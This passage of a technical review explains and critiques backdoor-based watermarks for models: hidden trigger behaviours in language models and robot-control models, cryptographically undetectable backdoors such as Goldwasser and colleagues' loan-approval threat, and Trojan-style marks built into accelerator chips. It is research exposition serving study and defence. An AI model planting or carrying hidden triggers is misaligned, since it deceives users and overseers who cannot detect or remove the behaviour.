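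It is less clear whether the models' other abilities stayed the same. *Backdoor4Good* covers the identity mark and three other hidden behaviours, such as a mode in which the model refuses harmful requests, with a separate version of each model for each behaviour. Li and colleagues describe the language-test scores of these versions as nearly identical. But on a test of whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, the four versions of Qwen2.5 scored between 72% and 86%, with the identity version at 76%, so at least one must differ from the unmarked model by 7 points or more. On another test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, every version of every model scored 50%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the same score, so this test could hardly have revealed any damage.

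The owner may also be unable to insert the tag in the system prompt, where it appeared during training. A company that runs a stolen model as a chatbot will normally write the system prompt itself and let customers type only the messages that come after it.

In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) hide the mark in the reasoning steps that many language models write out before they answer. If a maths problem contains the string "thgirypoc" ("copyright" backwards), the marked model adds superfluous checks to these steps but should still reach the right answer.

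The training never shows the model what such checks look like. For each problem $x$, the model writes $K$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and a program gives each one a reward $R(y_i)$. A solution earns points for a correct answer, for the right format and, if the trigger is present, for redundant checks in the right place. With $b$ as the average reward of the $K$ solutions and $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ as the probability that the model writes solution $y_i$, the loss is

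$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(R(y_i)-b\bigr)\log \pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Reducing it makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

On two models and two sets of problems, the extra checks appeared in at least 99.8% of solutions when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. In all four comparisons, the marked models were also more accurate than the unmarked ones on untriggered problems, by 0.09 to 2.94 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues treat the 2.94 points as the most that the mark reduced accuracy, although their figures show a gain. The gain may come from practice, since the training rewarded correct answers to maths problems. If so, it could be hiding a real loss of accuracy caused by the mark. A fairer comparison would give the unmarked model the same practice without the trigger.

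A more serious gap is that the mark may not prove copying. To check a suspect model, the owner uses the trigger together with a special system prompt, the one that brought out the redundant checks during training. The false-positive rate of zero covers only problems without the trigger, so it doesn't measure how an unmarked model would respond to the prompt and trigger together. An unmarked model that is good at following instructions might also add the checks, in which case they would not be evidence of copying.

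### Marks in robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and returns movements for a robot arm. Each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. A wrong answer on a key sample would move a real arm in the wrong way, which could be dangerous.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this with GuardVLA, a system described in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*. For two of the three models they tested, they hid the same six-bit message in every training picture by changing the pixels faintly. For the third, they warped the pictures slightly instead. They left the correct movements in the training data unchanged, so the model learns its normal task, but the altered pictures leave a trace in how it represents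 images.

To read this trace, the owner trains two extra parts. One is a replacement for the projector, which passes visual information to the language part of the model. The other is a classifier that estimates the probability that the model has the mark. Together they learn to distinguish the marked model from a model trained on clean pictures and from a model trained on pictures with randomly chosen other messages. To examine a suspect model, the owner replaces its projector with the new one and replaces the part that produces the movements with the classifier.

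The classifier's average confidence was at least 99.7% for the marked models and at most 0.6% for the comparison models. The mark's effect on the robots' success rates ranged from a loss of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 3.6 across the groups of tasks. When Sun and colleagues tried the classifier without the replacement projector, it was 98% confident that an officially released clean model was marked, compared with 0.01% with the projector. A trained detector can evidently respond to an accidental difference between models, so an owner would want to test it on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

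GuardVLA's mark is closer to the patterns that an owner reads directly from the weights than to a key-sample watermark. No picture makes the robot behave unusually in normal operation, and the owner has to swap modules inside the suspect model to check for the mark. Sun and colleagues assume that whoever runs the suspect model will provide access to the necessary modules.

### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

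Kaneko proves that anyone with enough examples can learn a trigger rule that an owner has trained into a model. Let $S$ be a set of inputs together with the information whether each one is a trigger, and let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the model that results from training on them. Define

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Train}(S) \text{ shows the hidden behaviour on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

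If the training succeeds, $h_S$ agrees with the owner's rule on nearly all inputs. Anyone with equally many examples of the same kind could then learn the rule by running the same training. So training on labelled examples cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from them. This matters little for a list of abstract images, where the examples themselves are the secret. But an owner who wants an endless supply of fresh key samples that nobody else can make, however many they have seen, has to write the rule into the network directly.

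In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a model. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

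The construction treats every input as a pair $(m, z)$. In a picture, $z$ could be the least significant bits of some of the pixel values, which have no visible effect, and $m$ could be the rest. A component that checks signatures runs alongside the original classifier $h$ and overrules it when it finds a valid one:

$$\hat h(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the chosen answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

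Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction as a threat. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. A model's owner could also use the construction as a watermark and turn any picture into a key sample by signing it.

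This comes closer than any trained mark to meeting Clements and Lao's condition that nothing should change except at the key samples. The marked model gives changed answers on a great many inputs, but no efficient procedure can find even one of them without the signing key, even with access to the whole network. Inputs near a key sample keep their original answers, because a signature with a wrong bit is invalid. But resizing or recompressing the picture therefore defeats the mark, as it would with any change at a single point. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate small changes.

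However, anyone who reads the network may recognise the checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues say they make no effort to prevent this. Their second construction is undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It tampers only with the random numbers at the start of training, but it works for just a few simple kinds of network. It also relies on adding the same secret change to every input, so a judge who saw a single altered input could trigger the behaviour on any other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both hidden from a reader of the weights and impossible for others to trigger.

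Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt so that fine-tuning by gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed put. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so the calculation gives zero for every weight, whatever the loss. The new network computes the same function as the original, has one extra layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor. But a thief who notices that fine-tuning does nothing can still change several weights at once by some other method.

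### A watermark with a signature checker

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a watermark on this idea. Their trigger set is 100 pictures of handwritten digits. The owner signs each picture and computes a new label for it from the picture and a secret key. An auditor receives the pictures, labels and signatures and submits them to the suspect model. If a signature is valid, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with the new label.

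The marked models gave the new label for all 100 pictures when the signatures were valid. Without valid signatures, they matched 14% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. For that 14%, the new label happened to match the classifier's own answer. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet because the classifier is unchanged.

The same method can show which customer leaked a model. The owner can use one set of trigger pictures for every customer and give each customer's copy its own list of labels. Ngo and colleagues simulated this with 100 customers. On CIFAR-10, each copy matched its own list perfectly and matched the other customers' lists 10% of the time on average, and never more than 23%.

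In these tests, the signature is an additional input. An ordinary image service doesn't accept one, so the owner would have to hide the signature in the picture. Ngo and colleagues did this when they used the construction for an attack. A 64-byte signature fitted into the small CIFAR-10 pictures, but a 2,420-byte signature meant to withstand quantum computers fitted only into the larger ImageNet pictures. Extracting and checking the longer signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture.

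It is also unclear how the checker determines which label to give. In one description, the label is part of the signed message, which works well. In the experiments, the message is only the picture, and the label is calculated with the secret key. The checker would then need either a stored list of labels or the secret key, and a thief with the file could read whichever one it contained.

Ngo and colleagues prove three things about the watermark:

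- Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot detect it. Without a valid signature, every answer comes from the classifier, so the marked and unmarked models respond identically.
- Nobody without the signing key can make new key samples, provided that the signature scheme is secure.
- It survives any change to the classifier's weights, because neither the check nor the replacement of the label uses those weights.

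The proof of the third claim assumes that the checker stays unchanged. This is unrealistic for the theft that Ngo and colleagues describe, in which someone obtains the model through malware or from an insider, because the thief then has the whole file, including the checker. The thief can delete the checker and connect the classifier straight to the output, with no training and no loss of accuracy. A mark that training has spread through the weights is at least harder to cut out.

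The guarantee would cover a customer who fine-tunes the classifier through an online service and never sees the file, but not a thief who has the file. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes strictly require the other side to have only query access, and they leave protection against someone who can read the network to future work. One could try to obfuscate the combined network so that a thief can't tell the checker apart from the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues think this might make a backdoor harder to remove without breaking the classifier, but they offer no proof.

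## How is the mark built into a chip?

The designer of an accelerator controls only the chip's arithmetic, not the weights, because customers bring their own networks. *DeepHardMark* (Clements and Lao, 2022) therefore starts from a chosen wrong label and searches for small changes to the key model's intermediate results that would produce it, discarding those that contribute little. The designer then builds the remaining changes into the chip as logic gates.

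### A mark derived from an attack

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer takes in the numbers the previous one produced. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an attacker chooses a layer and an input, and records the numbers that reach that layer when the network processes the input. When a trigger circuit detects those numbers, or numbers close to them, a payload circuit shifts the layer's output far enough to change the final answer. The attacker has to keep both circuits small, since a large addition could show up in physical measurements of the chip.

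An owner can use the same two circuits but has to be more careful than an attacker, who wants one network to fail. The owner sells the chip to people who run many different networks, and pays for every added gate. *DeepHardMark* therefore searches for a mark that alters few blocks and few operations.

### Which blocks to alter, and by how much

The owner first chooses a key model, a key sample and a wrong label. In their experiments, Clements and Lao used 18-layer image classifiers as key models. Their chip design had an array of 32 by 32 multiply-accumulate units, similar to the one in Google's TPU accelerators. Each unit holds a weight while inputs pass through it, and this scheme determines the mapping table $H$.

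The toy chip from earlier had two blocks and six operations, and altering only the first block gave $BH = (1\;0\;1\;0\;1\;0)$. Suppose the search proposes the changes $\delta = (32\;\;7\;\;0\;\,{-5}\;\,{-4}\;\;9)$. Then

$$\delta \odot BH = (32\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0\;\,{-4}\;\;0)$$

The first block should add 32 to the result of operation 1, subtract 4 from the result of operation 5 and leave the result of operation 3 unchanged. The changes to operations 2, 4 and 6 don't apply to this block because those operations run on the other one. Each changed operation will get its own trigger, so one block can handle its operations differently.

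To find $\delta$ and $B$, the program solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta,\,B}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(F_k^{\,\delta\odot BH}(x_k),\, y_k\bigr) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{1}^{T}B < c, \quad B\in\{0,1\}^M$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ works as it does in training, except that the target is the wrong label $y_k$ and the program adjusts the changes instead of the weights. $M$ is the number of blocks, $\mathbf{1}^{T}B$ is the number of selected blocks, and $c$ limits how many can be selected.

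The problem is hard because $\delta$ and $B$ are different kinds of unknowns. An entry of $\delta$ can be any number, so the program can change it slightly and see whether the loss falls. An entry of $B$ is either yes or no, so the program has no slope to follow. Trying every combination is infeasible, because there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to pick just ten blocks out of 1,024. Mathematicians call a problem with both continuous and whole-number unknowns a mixed-integer problem.

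The loss in the formula depends only on the key sample, so it doesn't measure how the altered blocks affect other inputs or customers' networks. The owner instead relies on the assumption that few changes and rare triggers will do little harm.

### A box and a sphere

Wu and Ghanem had published a method for yes/no problems of this sort in 2019, under the name ℓp-box ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). It lets the entries of $B$ take fractional values for a while and gradually draws them to 0 or 1. To do this, it describes the set of all yes/no masks as the place where two continuous shapes meet:

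$$\{0,1\}^M \;=\; [0,1]^M \;\cap\; \Bigl\{B : \bigl\|B-\tfrac12\mathbf{1}\bigr\|_2^2 = \tfrac{M}{4}\Bigr\}$$

The first shape is a box containing every mask whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The second is the surface of a sphere around the centre of the box, where every entry is ½. Inside the box, each entry differs from ½ by at most ½, so the squared differences add up to at most $M/4$. They reach $M/4$, the squared radius of the sphere, only if every entry is exactly 0 or 1. The two shapes therefore touch only at the corners of the box, which are the yes/no masks.

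For two blocks, the box is a square with sides of length 1, and the sphere is the circle through its corners. The mask $(0.9,\ 0.3)$ is close to one that alters only the first block. The nearest point to it on the circle is about $(1.13,\ 0.18)$, which lies outside the square. The nearest point to that in the square is $(1,\ 0.18)$. Repeating both steps gives $(1,\ 0.12)$, and further repeats approach the corner $(1,\ 0)$.

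The actual algorithm moves more gently, because it must also keep the key model's answer wrong. It maintains two companions of the mask, $S_1$ in the box and $S_2$ on the sphere, and updates $B$ in small steps of size $\epsilon$:

$$B \leftarrow B - \epsilon\Bigl[\tfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} + \rho_1(B-S_1)+Z_1 + \rho_2(B-S_2)+Z_2 + \bigl(\rho_3(\mathbf{1}^{T}B-c)+Z_3\bigr)\mathbf{1}\Bigr]$$

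The first term favours blocks that help to produce the wrong label. The terms with $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ pull $B$ towards its two companions. After each step, the program adds $\rho_1(B-S_1)$ to $Z_1$ and does the same for $Z_2$, so the pull gets stronger for as long as the masks disagree. (The 2022 paper misprints this rule, with $Z_1$ in place of $S_1$. The 2024 follow-up has it right.)

The last term handles the limit on the number of blocks. It lowers every entry of $B$ by the same amount if the mask selects more than $c$ blocks, and it can raise them if the mask selects fewer. In practice, $c$ is therefore a target as well as a limit, and a badly chosen $c$ gives a poor mask.

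The program starts with every block selected and no changes. It adjusts $\delta$ for a set number of steps, then $B$, then $\delta$ again, until the key model gives the wrong label with fewer than $c$ altered blocks. The owner can start with a high $c$ and lower it until the search fails. This usually leaves a small set of blocks, though not provably the smallest.

### Discarding the redundant changes

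So far, the search has limited the number of blocks but not the number of changed operations inside them. Each changed operation will need its own circuits, so the program next looks for the fewest changes that still produce the wrong label. It records which changes to keep in another row $R$ of zeros and ones.

A simple program would switch on the most helpful change, then the most helpful addition to it, and so on. This can use more changes than necessary when their effects overlap. Suppose the correct label leads the wrong one by 10 points in the key model's scores. Change A cuts the lead by 6, while B and C cut it by 5 each. A and B largely affect the same part of the computation, as do A and C, so either pair cuts the lead by only 8. B and C reinforce each other, so together they cut it by 11. The simple program picks A first and ends up needing all three changes, although B and C would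 have been enough.

*DeepHardMark* avoids this problem with a beam search, which language software uses to look for likely sentences. In each round, the program extends every candidate set by one change, runs the key model with each extended set, and keeps the $C$ sets with the lowest loss. With $C = 2$, it would keep both changes A and B after the first round and find the pair B and C in the second. A larger $C$ makes the program less likely to discard a good combination early.

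The drawback is that this method runs the key model many times. If 5,000 changes are left over from the first stage and the program keeps ten candidates, every round after the first takes about 50,000 runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large one.

### From a number to a few gates

The program now has a short list of operations and the amount by which each result should change on the key sample. A multiplier receives only bits, so it can't detect which photograph is being processed. The designer therefore has to express each change, such as adding 32, as a bit pattern that triggers it and a set of output bits to flip. The 2022 paper only outlines this step, but Clements and Lao describe it in detail in their 2024 follow-up.

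Let $v$ be the normal result of an operation on the key sample and $\delta$ the change that the search asks for. The bits to flip are

$$f = [v]_b \oplus [v+\delta]_b$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_b$ means the number in binary form. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree.

Take a block that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. On the key sample, it receives 2 and 11, so its result is 22, or 00010110 in binary. The search asks for 32 more, which makes 54, or 00110110. The two patterns differ in one place:

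$$00010110 \oplus 00110110 = 00100000$$

The payload is a single XOR gate on that output wire, with the trigger's signal as its other input. The gate passes the bit through unchanged when the signal is 0 and flips it when the signal is 1, which changes the result to 54.

The trigger compares the block's two inputs with the recorded pair, 00000010 and 00001011 (2 and 11 in binary). It can be a single AND of all 16 input wires, with an inverter on each of the 12 wires where the recorded bit is 0, so that it outputs 1 only if every bit matches. The trigger fires whenever the block multiplies 2 by 11, whichever network the chip is running, but not when it multiplies 1 by 22, even though the product is the same.

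Flipping the bit adds 32 if the bit is 0 and subtracts 32 if it is 1, so the same payload would turn a result of 54 into 22. Clements and Lao therefore compare the inputs exactly, which guarantees that the result before the flip is the one the designer planned for. The 2018 attack, by contrast, allows a trigger that fires on close matches.

The number of gates also depends on which bits differ. To turn 22 into 41, the payload would have to flip six bits, although the numbers are only 19 apart. The search doesn't account for this because it counts changed operations, not flipped bits. A designer might save some gates by choosing a nearby target value that needs fewer flips, as long as the key model still gives the wrong label.

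The search treats $\delta$ as continuous and might return an increase of 31.6, but the toy chip has to round the result to 53 or 54. If the mark changes operations in several layers, rounding in an early layer slightly alters the numbers that reach later ones, and a trigger set to match the exact original numbers there would not fire. The designer therefore has to record each trigger pattern with the earlier changes already in place. Clements and Lao checked their marks in a software simulation that flips the actual bits.

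How rare a trigger pattern is depends on the block's input. The 2022 paper shows the circuits inside a multiply-accumulate unit, but the 2024 experiments alter blocks that perform the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU block has only one input. If that input were an 8-bit number, the trigger would respond to one of just 256 possible values, some of which come up constantly. A 32-bit input has over four billion possible values, so an accidental exact match is much less likely.

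These triggers have no memory, so they respond only to the current input bits. Pilato and colleagues instead add a small state machine that recognises a secret sequence of inputs. Such a sequence is far less likely to occur by chance than a single input, but a longer sequence needs a larger state machine. Liu and colleagues designed a sequence-triggered Trojan for neural-network accelerators in 2020, so an owner could probably build a mark the same way.

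The gates go into the chip's description before design software turns it into a finished circuit. That software removes logic that has no effect, and Pilato and colleagues warn that it can delete a watermark made entirely of redundant signals. A trigger and its payload are safe from this because they change the result the chip gives for 2 × 11, and a correct tool has to preserve the chip's results.

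These steps produce a mark with one key sample. In their experiments, Clements and Lao computed a separate set of circuits for each pair of key model and key sample. An owner who wants ten key samples on the same chip may need up to ten times as many circuits, and customers' networks could set off any of the added triggers. Clements and Lao hope that later marks will carry more information, such as serial numbers or licence details.

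### Tightening the limit automatically

The 2024 version, DeepHardMark+, keeps the same three stages but improves the first two. In the original, the owner had to try one value of $c$ after another. Clements and Lao found that this led to inferior masks, and they made the algorithm adjust $c$ itself.

The limit starts at the total number of blocks. Whenever the program finds a valid mark, it remembers the current limit as $c_{\text{best}}$ and multiplies it by a fraction $\epsilon_c$, rounding up. Whenever it fails, it moves part of the way back:

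$$c \leftarrow \Bigl\lceil c + \tfrac{1}{T}\,(c_{\text{best}} - c)\Bigr\rceil$$

With 1,024 blocks, $\epsilon_c = \tfrac12$ and $T = 4$, the limit might fall from 1,024 to 512, 256, 128 and 64, with a valid mark each time. If the program then fails at 32, it raises the limit to 40, and then to 46 if 40 also fails. If 46 succeeds, it becomes the new record and the limit drops to 23. A larger $T$ makes the search upward after a failure slower and more thorough.

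Within each round of adjusting $B$, the program also lowers the limit in equal steps from the full number of blocks to the current $c$. The limit term pushes all the entries of $B$ down by the same amount. If the limit started low, that push could overwhelm the differences between useful and useless blocks before the loss had separated them.

The other improvement replaces the beam search, which ran the key model once for every possible addition. DeepHardMark+ still starts with all the changes switched off, but it then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of $R$, which estimates how much the corresponding change would help. One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives all the slopes at once. The program switches on the change with the greatest estimated effect and repeats this until the key model gives the wrong label.

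A slope describes the effect of a tiny increase in a change, but the program switches each change fully on. The estimates can therefore be wrong, and some early choices turn out to be unnecessary. To correct this, the program switches off the changes with the smallest estimated effect until the wrong label disappears, then again switches on the most useful ones. It repeats these two steps until both toggle the same changes.

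The saving in computation let Clements and Lao move from 1,024 blocks to a 128-by-128 array of 16,384 blocks. They could also use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as key models. On this larger design, however, the search sometimes found no mark.

### Moving the key sample as well

Both versions take the key sample as given. In their paper on signature alignment, also from 2024, Clements and Lao tested how much the choice of key sample matters. For each of three image datasets, they took 100 random key samples and raised the limit on changed operations until the original kind of search succeeded for all 100. The largest mark altered 17 to 22 operations, depending on the dataset.

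A tighter limit was generally associated with fewer changed operations, but not with a smaller effect on the key model's accuracy. The indirect protection described above is therefore weaker than it looked, at least within this range. Key samples with the same limit also gave very different results. Replacing a bad key sample with an average one could improve a mark by up to 70% on the study's measures.

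The likely reason is the input's distance from the decision boundary. If the key model scores "dog" far above "cat" for a photograph, the circuits have to change those scores a lot to get the answer "cat", but if "dog" is only just ahead, one or two changed operations may be enough.

Signature alignment therefore adjusts the photograph and the circuits together. The program adds a faint pattern $p$ to the original picture and solves

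$$\min_{\delta,\,\eta,\,p}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(F_k^{\,\delta\odot\eta}(x_k+p),\, y_k\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\eta| < c, \quad F_k(x_k+p) = y_0, \quad \|p\|_\infty < \epsilon_p$$

Here $y_0$ is the picture's correct label and $y_k$ is again the wrong label the owner chose. The mask $\eta$ now selects individual operations instead of whole blocks, so $c$ limits the number of circuits directly. The last condition keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon_p$ of its original value. The designer still needs the hardware mapping afterwards to know which block should receive each circuit.

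The condition $F_k(x_k+p) = y_0$ means that the key model must still give the right answer on an unmarked chip. Without it, the program could find a pattern $p$ that fools the key model without any help from the circuits, and then set every entry of $\eta$ to zero. The picture $x_k+p$ would then be what researchers call an adversarial example. It would produce the wrong answer the owner wants with no added gates, but it would do so on every chip, so the answer could not show which chips carry the mark.

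To respect the condition, the program pulls the picture in two directions. Each step that adjusts $p$ reduces the sum

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(F_k^{\,\delta\odot\eta}(x_k+p),\,y_k\bigr) + c_p\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(F_k(x_k+p),\,y_0\bigr)$$

The first part favours the wrong label on the marked chip, and the second favours the right label on an unmarked one. The constant $c_p$ sets the balance between them. If "dog" leads "cat" by 3 points on the original photograph, the program might alter the photograph to reduce the lead to 0.2 points, and the marked chip's circuits would then change the scores enough to put "cat" ahead.

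The algorithm alternates between two loops. One shrinks $\eta$ with the box-and-sphere method until the number of changed operations is below the limit. The other adjusts $p$ and $\delta$ together until the marked chip gives the wrong label. The algorithm halves the limit about every five rounds and stops when it can no longer find a valid mark. This method abandons some key samples, but those tend to be the ones that would have needed many circuits.

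On the 32 by 32 array, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the share of the key model's operations that the mark changes fell from 0.18% to about 0.007%. For the ImageNet classifier, it fell by a factor of more than a thousand.

The second loop, as published, ends as soon as the marked chip gives the wrong label, without checking what an unmarked chip would answer. The second part of the sum favors the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, so an owner should test this separately. The condition also doesn't set how far the right label has to lead. An unmarked chip may mislabel a picture very close to the boundary just because it rounds numbers differently from the simulated chip. The owner could require a larger lead, which would take a few more circuits, and should in any case try the key sample on several kinds of unmarked hardware.

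### Other ways to mark an accelerator since 2024

These three algorithms appear to have had no direct successor since April 2024. The closest newer scheme, from *Exploiting Retina Biometric Fused with Encoded Hash* (Chaurasia and Sengupta, 2024), marks a circuit for convolution, the operation that takes up most of the computing time in many image classifiers. Software that generates such a circuit has to choose which register (a small storage cell) holds each intermediate value, and there are usually many valid choices. The scheme derives a signature partly from a scan of the designer's retina and uses it to influence these choices.

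They report no design overhead, and a chance between about one in a million and one in a billion that an unrelated design carries the same signature. The signature doesn't change what the circuit calculates. As with a layout mark, the owner can't read the signature remotely.

Other recent work protects the model that runs on the chip. *HDMark* (2026) concerns hyperdimensional computing, in which a classifier turns each input into a very long vector and compares it with a stored prototype for every class. The owner adds a signature to the prototypes, and the accelerator can check it with its existing circuits. If someone copies the accelerator and loads a different model, the copy won't contain the signature. *LLA*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, adds a locking module to the accelerator and hides key bits in the model that can ruin its performance. This is meant to stop a thief from using the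 model, but it provides no evidence of who designed the chip.

An accelerator's designer could also use newer marks made for chips in general. *RTLMarker* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) watermarks circuit descriptions written by language models. *Automated Physical Design Watermarking Leveraging Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to find regions of a layout where a mark will do little harm, then confines chosen cells to such a region. Kahng and Liu use, among other things, the order of neighbouring cells. For each selected pair in a row, the secret key determines which cell goes on the left.

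A layout mark belongs to one layout. Kahng and Liu state that their scheme does not cover someone who makes a new layout from the same circuit description. The gates that *DeepHardMark* adds are part of the circuit, so a new layout of the stolen circuit would contain them too. A designer could use both kinds of mark on the same chip, since the order of the cells does not affect the signals the triggers receive.

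## Does a marked chip behave like the original on everything else?

In simulations, a marked chip behaves nearly the same as the original on everything else. Clements and Lao's first marks changed the accuracy of the networks they tested by less than 0.7 percentage points on average, and their later ones left it unchanged. However, the added circuits still fired on ordinary inputs in most of the networks, and accuracy doesn't capture every effect of this. Clements and Lao report no manufactured chip, so all these figures come from software.

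### How Clements and Lao measured the effects

To find out how a mark affects a network's answers, they ran the network in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and flipped the bits that the added circuits would flip. To find out how the mark affects a chip's size, power and speed, they added the circuits to the description of an accelerator and ran design software that turns such a description into gates and estimates all three. They did this for FPGAs and for ASICs, which are chips with fixed logic.

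They use four measures. The embedding success rate is the share of $K$ key samples for which the marked chip gives the chosen answer:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F_k^{\,\delta_k}(x_k)=y_k\bigr]\times 100\%$$

Here $\delta_k$ stands for the changes that the mark for key sample $x_k$ makes, and the bracket counts as 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy difference compares the key model's accuracy on ordinary test images with and without the mark. The fidelity difference does the same for any other network $F$:

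$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \bigl|\text{Acc}(F_k^{\,\delta_k})-\text{Acc}(F_k)\bigr| \qquad\quad \Delta\text{Fid} = \bigl|\text{Acc}(F^{\,\delta_k})-\text{Acc}(F)\bigr|$$

Customers never run the key model, so the fidelity difference is what matters to them. The triggering ratio is the number of times the triggers fire divided by the number of evaluations. Clements and Lao interpret it as the share of targeted operations that the mark alters by mistake.

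### The first marks

*DeepHardMark* found a mark for every key sample, because Clements and Lao raised the limit on altered blocks until the search succeeded. According to their 2024 account of these experiments, they used 25 key samples for each of three datasets and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images. The table gives averages and standard deviations for 18-layer key models.

| Dataset | Accuracy difference (points) | Fidelity difference (points) | Increase in chip area (%) |
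|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.12 ± 0.80 | 0.22 ± 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.30 ± 0.42 | 0.25 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 0.72 |
| ImageNet | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.68 ± 0.47 | 0.99 ± 0.44 |

In their abstract, Clements and Lao report a loss of only 0.009% for ImageNet, but in their results that number appears only for two CIFAR-10 networks. The ImageNet loss in the results is 0.67 points, more than 70 times as large, which is a net change of about seven answers on 1,000 test images.

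The fidelity difference for CIFAR-10 also has an odd spread. It is never negative, so it can average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.80 only if a few values are very large, here around 5 points. Either some mark seriously damaged a network, or the published figure is wrong.

The effect depends on which network the customer runs. Clements and Lao tested the CIFAR-10 marks on seven other networks. In four VGG networks, the triggering ratio was 0.67% to 0.78%, and accuracy changed by 0.21 to 0.26 points. In two ResNets and a DenseNet, which are newer designs, the ratio was 0.14% to 0.26%, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 points.

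The marking circuits take up little space and use little power. With a mark, the FPGA design needed 4,435 lookup tables instead of 4,427, and its estimated power rose from 0.592 to 0.593 watts. An ASIC version of the same array grew by 0.054%. TinyTPU, a small open-source accelerator modelled on Google's chips, grew by 0.144%. Neither ASIC design became slower.

These overheads are for a single mark picked at random, which was probably small. Lookup tables on this kind of FPGA have six inputs, so eight of them are about enough to recognise one 32-bit pattern and flip one bit. The average CIFAR-10 mark added 0.22% to the chip's area, four times as much as this one. The 2022 paper names a Xilinx FPGA, but the 2024 follow-up gives the same percentage increases for an Intel one. Such different chips are unlikely to give identical results, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

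### The later marks

On the array of 16,384 blocks, DeepHardMark+ found a mark for more than 90% of key samples on large image classifiers and for more than 65% on two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each mark for a language model targeted less than 0.001% of the model's operations.

For these language models, Clements and Lao report only the success rate and the size of the marks, so the effect on other answers is unknown. The models were also an easy case because they only sort film reviews into positive and negative. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, can run to hundreds of words, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

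Signature alignment, which adjusts the key sample along with the circuits, gave the best results. Clements and Lao tried 100 random key samples for each of eight ImageNet classifiers and tested the marks on 5,000 images. They found no change in the accuracy of the key models or of an 18-layer ResNet that they ran on the same simulated chips. The last column of the table shows how often a trigger fired by mistake.

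| Key model | Success rate (%) | Mistaken triggering |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 95 | 1 in 16,000 operations |
| ResNet50 | 90 | 1 in 4 million |
| VGG11 | 100 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| VGG13 | 92 | 1 in 660,000 |
| VGG16 | 87 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| DenseNet101 | 87 | 1 in 5,500 |
| ViT-16 | 100 | none seen |
| ViT-32 | 100 | none seen |

The average success rate is 93.9%, although the paper's text gives 92.6%. A failure isn't a serious problem for an owner, who can try another photograph. The hardware overhead also fell, to 0.001% of TinyTPU's area and 0.034% of the 32 by 32 array's.

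### Why other inputs set off the circuits

A trigger compares only the bits that enter its block, so images other than the key sample can set it off. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, while the multiplier in the earlier example takes only 16, so a vast number of images must produce the same 16 bits at some point. Clements and Lao acknowledge that they can't guarantee the mark will stay inactive on other data.

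Other images usually still keep their original label, probably because they set off only a few of the mark's triggers, while the key sample sets off all of them. The search selected changes that together produce the wrong label, so a few of them, often at a different point in the network, will rarely be enough to change the label.

*DeepHardMark*'s triggers fired surprisingly often. If all values of an 8-bit input were equally common, a trigger for one of them would fire 0.39% of the time, which is in the middle of the measured range. With a 32-bit input, it would fire about once in four billion evaluations, millions of times less often than measured. So either the inputs had few possible values or the trigger patterns were common. Zero is an obvious candidate for a common pattern, because ReLU blocks pass so many zeros to the next layer. A designer could count how often each pattern occurs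 in a range of networks and reject marks that rely on a common one, but the published searches don't do this.

The DenseNet in the table kept the same accuracy even though about 180 triggers fired by mistake for every million operations, each changing a number inside the network. The scores for the labels probably changed slightly. A customer who uses only the top label would notice nothing, but one who uses the scores, for example to send uncertain cases to a human, might notice the difference.

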